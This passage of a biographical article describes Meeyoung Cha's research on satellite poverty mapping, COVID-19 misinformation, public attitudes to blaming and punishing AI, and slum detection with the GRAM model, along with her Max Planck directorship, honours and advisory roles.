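The team then compared images from 2016 and 2019, a period in which the United Nations and others tightened sanctions on North Korea. Scores rose in 45% of the squares, mostly in and around Pyongyang. If two squares were otherwise similar but one was twice as far from the capital, the farther square's 2019 score, relative to its 2016 score, was about 16% lower than the nearer one's. Squares in zones the government had set aside for farming did about 28% better than squares outside any zone, and those in tourism zones did about 35% better. Zones for industry and export processing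 showed no clear difference. Changes in night-time light did not follow the same pattern.

Ahn and colleagues do not claim that sanctions caused any of this. The tourism result should also be read with caution, because new roads and hotels raise the score as soon as they are visible from above. The score for the Kalma beach resort in Wonsan rose during its construction, which shows that the state was spending money there but not that the resort was earning any.

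### False claims about COVID-19

In March 2020 Cha's group and researchers from Ewha Womans University in Seoul started Facts before Rumors, a campaign against false claims about COVID-19. Many of the claims had appeared in China before surfacing elsewhere, so the researchers collected fact-checks from countries that had already seen a claim and sent them to countries where it might arrive next. Cha's earlier rumour detectors, by contrast, could work only after a rumour had begun to spread.

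Alongside the campaign, Cha, the Ewha nursing researcher Chiyoung Cha and colleagues measured how widely the claims had spread, and reported the results in *Prevalence of Misinformation and Factchecks on the COVID-19 Pandemic in 35 Countries* (2021). They chose 11 health claims from more than 200 that Chinese fact-checkers had examined. One was that eating eggs every day cures the virus, and another was that holding your breath for ten seconds tests for it. Between early April and mid-May 2020 they asked 1,257 people in 85 countries whether they had seen each claim and whether they had seen an official source confirm or deny it. They recruited people through their own social media and through a company that places surveys in mobile apps and gives users rewards such as extra lives in a game.

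The analysis covers the 35 countries with at least 15 respondents. People in poorer countries had seen more of the claims, with a rank correlation of −0.72 between exposure and income per head. More than 82% of all respondents had seen at least part of the claim that the virus spreads only in cold, dry weather, while the claim about eggs circulated mainly in Asia. A 1% rise in exposure to the claims was associated with only a 0.64% rise in exposure to the fact-checks.

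For a country with only fifteen respondents, the margin of error is about 25 percentage points either way if half of them have seen a claim. That assumes a random sample, and people who answer surveys for extra lives are not one. Averaging over 11 claims and 35 countries removes some of the noise, so the link with income may well be real, but the figure for any single country is unreliable. Cha and colleagues also concluded that fact-checks travel more slowly than false claims, but a survey taken once can measure only how many people each had reached by then, not how fast they spread. The group's follow-up survey, *Misinformation, believability, and vaccine acceptance over 40 countries*, again found wide exposure: 84.2% of participants had come across a false claim about drugs and 77.1% one about the weather.

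According to Cha's CV, the campaign brought fact-checks to about 50,000 people in 151 countries. That is impressive for a research group, but nobody appears to have measured whether those people believed fewer false claims or behaved differently as a result. The 35-country survey can't be used to measure this because it did not compare people who had seen the campaign with people who hadn't. Respondents who had seen more of the false claims thought fact-checks were more useful to their community, but that is evidence of demand for fact-checks, not of their effect. To measure an effect, researchers need an experiment like the ones in *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries*, which tested in 2021 whether corrections changed people's beliefs and attitudes to vaccines.

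Cha told the Max Planck Society's magazine that her group could spread fact-checks before the false claims arrived. That is plausible for some claims and countries, but the claim about the weather had reached most respondents within weeks of the campaign's launch, so many people must have heard it before any fact-check from the group could reach them.

### Who is to blame when an AI system decides

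Cha's group also studied how people judge AI systems that make decisions about others. If a system that learns by itself causes harm, its designers may not have been able to foresee it, and the system can't feel guilt or pay damages. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Cha worked with Gabriel Lima, a student in the group, and Nina Grgić-Hlača of MPI-SWS, Cha's former institute, to find out whom the public would hold responsible.

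Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) based *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* on bail decisions, in which a judge decides whether a defendant can go free until trial. Some American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or fail to appear. The researchers took 100 real cases from Broward County, Florida, and converted COMPAS scores of 1 to 5 to "grant bail" and scores of 6 to 10 to "deny bail".

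They ran two online experiments with American participants, 200 in one and 194 in the other after attention checks. In the first, a human judge followed bail advice from either an AI program or another judge. In the second, which used a hypothetical scenario, either the program or a judge made the bail decision alone. Each participant read eight cases, covering every combination of AI or human, bail granted or denied, and reoffending or not. After each case, they rated statements about the adviser or decision-maker from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). The statements covered eight meanings of responsibility, from having the authority to do a task to deserving blame for the result.

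Participants assigned humans more responsibility than AI for the task itself. They rated humans higher on authority, skill, having the job of protecting the defendant's rights or preventing crime, and the duty to see that this happened. The researchers found no significant difference between humans and AI in ratings for causing the outcome, deserving blame or owing compensation. They explain this with a theory that people assign blame by first asking who caused the harm. For both humans and AI, participants agreed most that the decision-maker should justify its decisions.

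Blame and compensation had the lowest ratings for both machines and judges, so participants were about equally reluctant to blame either. However, the absence of a significant difference doesn't prove that the ratings were the same. Participants in the advice experiment were asked only about the adviser, so the results don't show whether a judge who follows a program's bad advice gets less blame than one who decides alone, or how much people would blame the company that sold the program. Those questions matter more in practice, because a court or a company would benefit if the public blamed the software. The participants were also younger than Americans in general and much more liberal.

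A second project examined whether people would want to punish AI systems. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima et al., 2021) reports two studies with 3,559 participants in total. Lima and Cha wrote it with Chihyung Jeon, who works on science policy at KAIST, and Kyung Sin Park, a law professor at Korea University. The project started from a proposal to make AI systems and robots legal persons, as companies are, so that courts could hold them liable.

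Participants wanted to punish automated systems that had caused harm, even though they did not think such systems had minds. They also doubted that punishment would deter the systems or give wrongdoers what they deserved. They were unwilling to let the systems be physically independent or own assets, although a court can't fine a system that has no assets. The researchers conclude that the law can't easily satisfy the public's desire to punish these systems.

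The researchers suggest that the important part of this wish may be reform, meaning changing the machine so that it doesn't do the same thing again. If so, the conflict is smaller than it looks, because a regulator can order a company to correct or withdraw a product without making the product a legal person. Other readings are possible because the researchers did not control what kind of machine people had in mind. Someone who pictures a walking robot may judge it differently from someone who pictures a program on a server.

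The demand for explanations in the bail study raises another problem. According to the IBS Data Science Group, Lima and Grgić-Hlača argued in a workshop paper that won a prize in 2022 that explanations generated after a decision may conflict with how the public sees an AI system's agency and blame. A program that gives reasons may look more like someone who could have chosen otherwise, and people may then blame it instead of those who built it or chose to use it. Researchers are still studying why people want to punish AI at all, and *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025), which cites the group's studies, treats this as an open question.

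## Director at the Max Planck Institute in Bochum, since December 2023

Cha became a scientific director in Bochum in December 2023, according to MPI-SP. IBS announced the appointment in January 2024 and said she would start leading her research group there in June, as The Asia Business Daily's *First Korean Appointed as Director of Germany's Max Planck Institute* reported. She moved to Germany that spring, and her team was still moving when the Max Planck Society's magazine profiled her late in 2024.

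The Max Planck Society's *Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy (MPI-SP)* lists Cha as one of six directors. The other five (Gilles Barthe, Thorsten Holz, Christof Paar, Peter Schwabe and Carmela Troncoso) work on cryptography and the security of computer systems. Cha's department mainly studies people, and she also belongs to the society's Human Sciences Section, which covers the humanities and social sciences.

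The Asia Business Daily called Cha the first South Korean national among about 300 Max Planck directors. The climate scientist Sarah Kang, then a professor at South Korea's Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology, had received a Max Planck directorship in August 2023. Korean reports described Kang as a scientist of Korean descent and Cha as the first Korean national, a distinction missing from headlines about the "first Korean" director.

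Official biographies differ on which Korean posts Cha still holds. The Max Planck Society's CV page lists joint positions at KAIST and IBS, but it includes no honour after 2022 and is probably out of date. The Lamarr Institute's *Prof. Dr. Meeyoung Cha* and Ruhr University Bochum's *Meeyoung Cha appointed APL Professor* both list KAIST as a current post and IBS as a past one. She is therefore still a professor at KAIST and has almost certainly left IBS, most likely in 2024, when Daum News still described her as a chief investigator.

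She has also become an adjunct professor of computer science at Ruhr University Bochum, where she works on usability in CASA, a large research programme on computer security. She is an associated principal investigator for trustworthy AI at the Lamarr Institute, a German centre for machine learning.

### The Data Science for Humanity group

Cha leads the Data Science for Humanity group, which studies how digital technology affects people's behaviour, public debate and trust. In her interview with the ACM, she named misinformation, privacy and algorithmic bias as its main subjects. Newer subjects include harm caused by machines, persuasion by AI, and unlearning. Unlearning means removing something a trained model has learned, such as a person's private data, without retraining the model from scratch.

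Cha told the ACM that she tries to bring together people from geography, neuroscience, journalism, economics and physics as well as computer science. The geographer Jeasurk Yang, a lead author of the North Korean satellite study, was a postdoctoral researcher in the group from 2024 to 2026 and is now an assistant professor at Chonnam National University in South Korea. Yang had studied slums with qualitative methods before turning to satellite images, and slums became one of the group's main subjects.

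### Finding slums in unfamiliar cities

A computer model can learn to recognise slums in satellite images if someone has already drawn the boundaries of some slums. But roofs, materials and street layouts differ so much between countries that a model trained in one often fails in another, and the places with the poorest records have few mapped boundaries to train on.

*Generalizable Slum Detection from Satellite Imagery with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) presents GRAM, a system meant to solve this. The lead authors, Sumin Lee and Sungwon Park, both of MPI-SP and KAIST, worked with Yang, Cha and the KAIST economist Jihee Kim. They trained GRAM on 12 cities in Africa, Asia and the Americas, including Nairobi, Mumbai and Rio de Janeiro, and tested it on Dar es Salaam, Kampala and Maputo.

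The training images were 2,714,489 square tiles, each about 300 metres across, with a resolution of about 1.2 metres per pixel. Only 86,752 tiles had boundaries checked by people. The team trained a first model on all the tiles, using the checked boundaries where they existed, and used it to predict the missing ones. GRAM was then trained partly on those predictions.

GRAM has a shared network, which learns what slums have in common, and 12 small "experts", which learn regional differences. For each small piece of an image, the gating network for the image's city scores every expert and picks the top two. It then converts their scores into weights with the same formula that the customs model DATE used for its rules.

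Left alone, the experts might all learn the same thing. Lee and colleagues therefore rewarded the model for having different cities use different experts, which they measured with mutual information:

I = Σ P(d,e) × log[P(d,e) / (P(d) × P(e))]

P(d,e) is the share of cases that come from city d and go to expert e, P(d) is the city's share of all cases, and P(e) is the expert's. Suppose two cities have the same number of cases and there are two experts. If each city splits its cases equally between the experts, every P(d,e) is 1/4, the logarithms are all zero and so is I. If each city sends all its cases to a different expert, I is log 2, or about 0.69, the highest value possible in this case.

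When GRAM meets a new city, it has no boundaries to learn from, so it adapts by learning from its own best guesses:

1. A separate program picks the training city that each image most resembles. It generally matched Dar es Salaam and Maputo with Cape Town, and Kampala with Nairobi, without any information about location.
2. GRAM maps the slums in the image as if it came from that city, then maps them again as if it came from each of the other 11.
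3. It adds up how closely the first map agrees with the other 11, which gives the image a stability score.
4. It keeps the half of the images with the highest scores and trains itself further on its own maps of them.

Agreement among the experts doesn't guarantee that a map is right, because they share most of the network and can make the same mistakes. But it was a much better filter than the model's confidence. In Dar es Salaam, GRAM scored 0.859 with the agreement test, 0.818 with no filter and only 0.463 when it kept the images with the highest confidence.

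These scores are based on intersection over union, the area that both the model and the true map mark as slum, divided by the area that at least one of them marks. If a slum covers 100 hectares and the model marks 100 hectares, of which 80 are right, the result is 80/120, or 0.67. The team calculated the same figure for the land outside slums and averaged the two:

| Method | Dar es Salaam | Kampala | Maputo |
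|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no experts | 0.681 | 0.716 | 0.800 |
| Experts, no adaptation to the new city | 0.806 | 0.800 | 0.900 |
| BeCoTTA, an earlier method with experts, plus the agreement test | 0.741 | 0.844 | 0.904 |
| GRAM | 0.859 | 0.870 | 0.907 |

The experts account for between 55% (in Kampala) and 93% (in Maputo) of the improvement over the ordinary model. Adapting to the new city helped a good deal in Dar es Salaam and Kampala but added almost nothing in Maputo, where GRAM was also only 0.003 ahead of BeCoTTA.

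The averages make GRAM look better at finding slums than it is, because most of a city isn't slum and that part is easier to get right. The paper also gives average precision and recall, which can be used to work out approximate figures for slums alone. In Dar es Salaam, GRAM's intersection over union for slums was about 0.75, compared with about 0.47 for the ordinary model. Both found roughly 88% of the slum area, but about half of what the ordinary model marked as slum was something else, compared with about a sixth for GRAM. This is a bigger practical gain than the averages show, since a city that used the ordinary model's map would send about half its help to the wrong places. The same calculation explains the score of 0.463, which is about what a map with almost no slums on it would get.

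Lee and colleagues then applied GRAM to images from different years. Slums grew from 35.3% of Maputo in 2016 to 41.2% in 2023, and from 8.4% of Kampala in 2015 to 8.6% in 2023. In Dar es Salaam they shrank from 17.3% in 2015 to 12.6% in 2022. The change in Kampala is too small to be meaningful, because GRAM missed roughly a seventh of the slum area there in testing. The other two changes are more likely to be real, although differences in image quality could also shift the figures. Boundaries drawn by people for both years would show whether the changes are real.

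Satellite images also can't show everything that makes a settlement a slum. The United Nations defines a slum as a settlement that lacks one or more basic conditions, such as durable housing, enough living space, clean water, sanitation and secure tenure. GRAM can detect crowded, irregular buildings, but not whether they have running water or whether the residents are at risk of eviction. A government could use GRAM's maps to decide where to send surveyors, but it would still need to survey those areas.

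The paper won the award for best paper on AI for social impact at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. *Slum Detection and Density Mapping with AlphaEarth Foundations* (2026), an evaluation by another team, calls GRAM the state of the art but says that its need for very sharp images and heavy computing limits its use worldwide. That team tested whether a ready-made 64-number summary of each spot on the map could be used instead. It also warned that many studies test their models on random tiles from the cities they trained on, which makes the models look more general than they are. Lee and colleagues avoided this by testing on whole cities left out of training, but they used only three, all in Africa, which is a small test for a system meant to work everywhere.

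Yang, Lee, Park and Cha have also used AI to detect gers, the round tents in which many Mongolians live, and found that the progress of informal housing there slowed after the pandemic.

### AI-written text and conflicting facts

Like slum detectors, programs that recognise AI-written text can fail on data unlike what they were trained on. One trained on news articles may partly have learned what news looks like, and then fail on essays or product reviews. In *Enhancing Domain Generalization for Robust Machine-Generated Text Detection*, Park, Han and Cha (2025) worked on making such detectors reliable on new kinds of text.

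A related question is which source a language model relies on when what it learned in training (its parametric knowledge) conflicts with the text that a user or search tool gives it (its in-context knowledge). Minsung Kim, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge in Language Models*, describe this as depending on the model's confidence. A model relies on its training when its confidence in a fact is very high, and otherwise tends to follow the text.

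That is useful if the text is false and harmful if what the model learned is out of date. It also matters for fact-checking, where a model often has to compare a claim with documents it has just retrieved. If a false claim was common enough in the training data to make the model confident in it, a correct document may not change its answer. Developers therefore need to give the model better documents and also find out which training data makes it overconfident.

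### Public statements on AI

Cha is looking beyond detection because she thinks AI-generated misinformation spreads too fast for detectors. She told the ACM that AI agents are becoming more persuasive and autonomous, which raises questions about influence, trust and people's control over their own decisions. She wants researchers to address these risks before they become problems for society as a whole.

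Experiments published since then support part of this concern. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla found that a chatbot that covertly argued against people's views on an economic policy for eight weeks moved opinion by only 1 percentage point. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

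In the Max Planck Society's profile of her, Cha said that whether social media helps or harms society depends largely on the platforms' algorithms, which currently aim to keep people online as long as possible and maximise profit. She is sure that companies could just as well design them to show people things that improve their lives, and she wants her group to study how. Her plans include working with other Max Planck institutes to study how the brain processes social media posts, which she hopes will help against fake news, hate speech and damage to mental health.

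She is probably right that this is technically possible, but a platform can count the minutes someone spends on it much more easily than it can measure whether they were well spent. Brain research may help produce a good measure, but a company that earns its money from advertising would still have little reason to adopt it if people then spent less time on the site.

### Honours

Cha received the Korean Young Information Scientist Award in 2019, the year she started at IBS. Her later honours mostly recognise her applied work.

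In 2024 she won the Hong Jin-ki Creator Award in science and technology. It is also called the Yumin Award, after the pen name of Hong Jin-ki, a co-founder of the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo. Daum News reported that she won for using AI on social problems such as poverty and misinformation, and cited the customs project, the satellite maps and the COVID-19 campaign. It also reported that Unicef had used her analysis of the link between urban green space and happiness in developed countries.

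The ACM named her a Distinguished Member for her contributions to computational social science, specifically her research on misinformation, fraud detection and poverty mapping.

In 2026 the South Korean government awarded her the Innovation Medal, the second-highest grade of its Order of Science and Technology Merit, for applying AI and big data to social problems such as fake news and poverty. She was one of 164 people honoured at the government's annual science and technology day, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Meeyoung Cha awarded the Order of Science and Technology Merit*. Cha thanked KAIST and IBS for supporting her research when the field was new and unfamiliar. In *News 2026* (2026), her former institute, MPI-SWS, described the award as one of the country's highest honours for science and technology.

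### Advisory work

According to the World Health Summit, Cha has worked with the World Customs Organization and with the Asia-Pacific office of UN Global Pulse, which applies data science to the United Nations' work. She spoke at the summit in October 2024, on a panel about whether AI can strengthen public trust in science. Earlier that autumn, she spoke to German and South Korean delegates in Dresden about cooperation in AI. She argued that Germany has strong industry and exceptional research facilities, while South Korea has many talented young AI researchers. She sees herself as a go-between for the two countries.

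According to the Max Planck Society's profile, Cha also sits on a body that advises the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, on the ethics of AI. The World Health Summit's biography identifies it as the High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. But Cha isn't listed in the United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023), where the member from South Korea is Haksoo Ko, then head of the country's data protection commission. The body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (United Nations, 2024), doesn't name her as a member either.

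She therefore doesn't seem to have been a member. The body had 39 members and sat for 12 months from 26 October 2023, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, so its term was over by the end of 2024. It consulted more than 2,000 outside experts and others, and in March 2024 it held the first meetings of a consultative network. Cha may have advised it in that way, which could easily be misreported as membership in a short biography.
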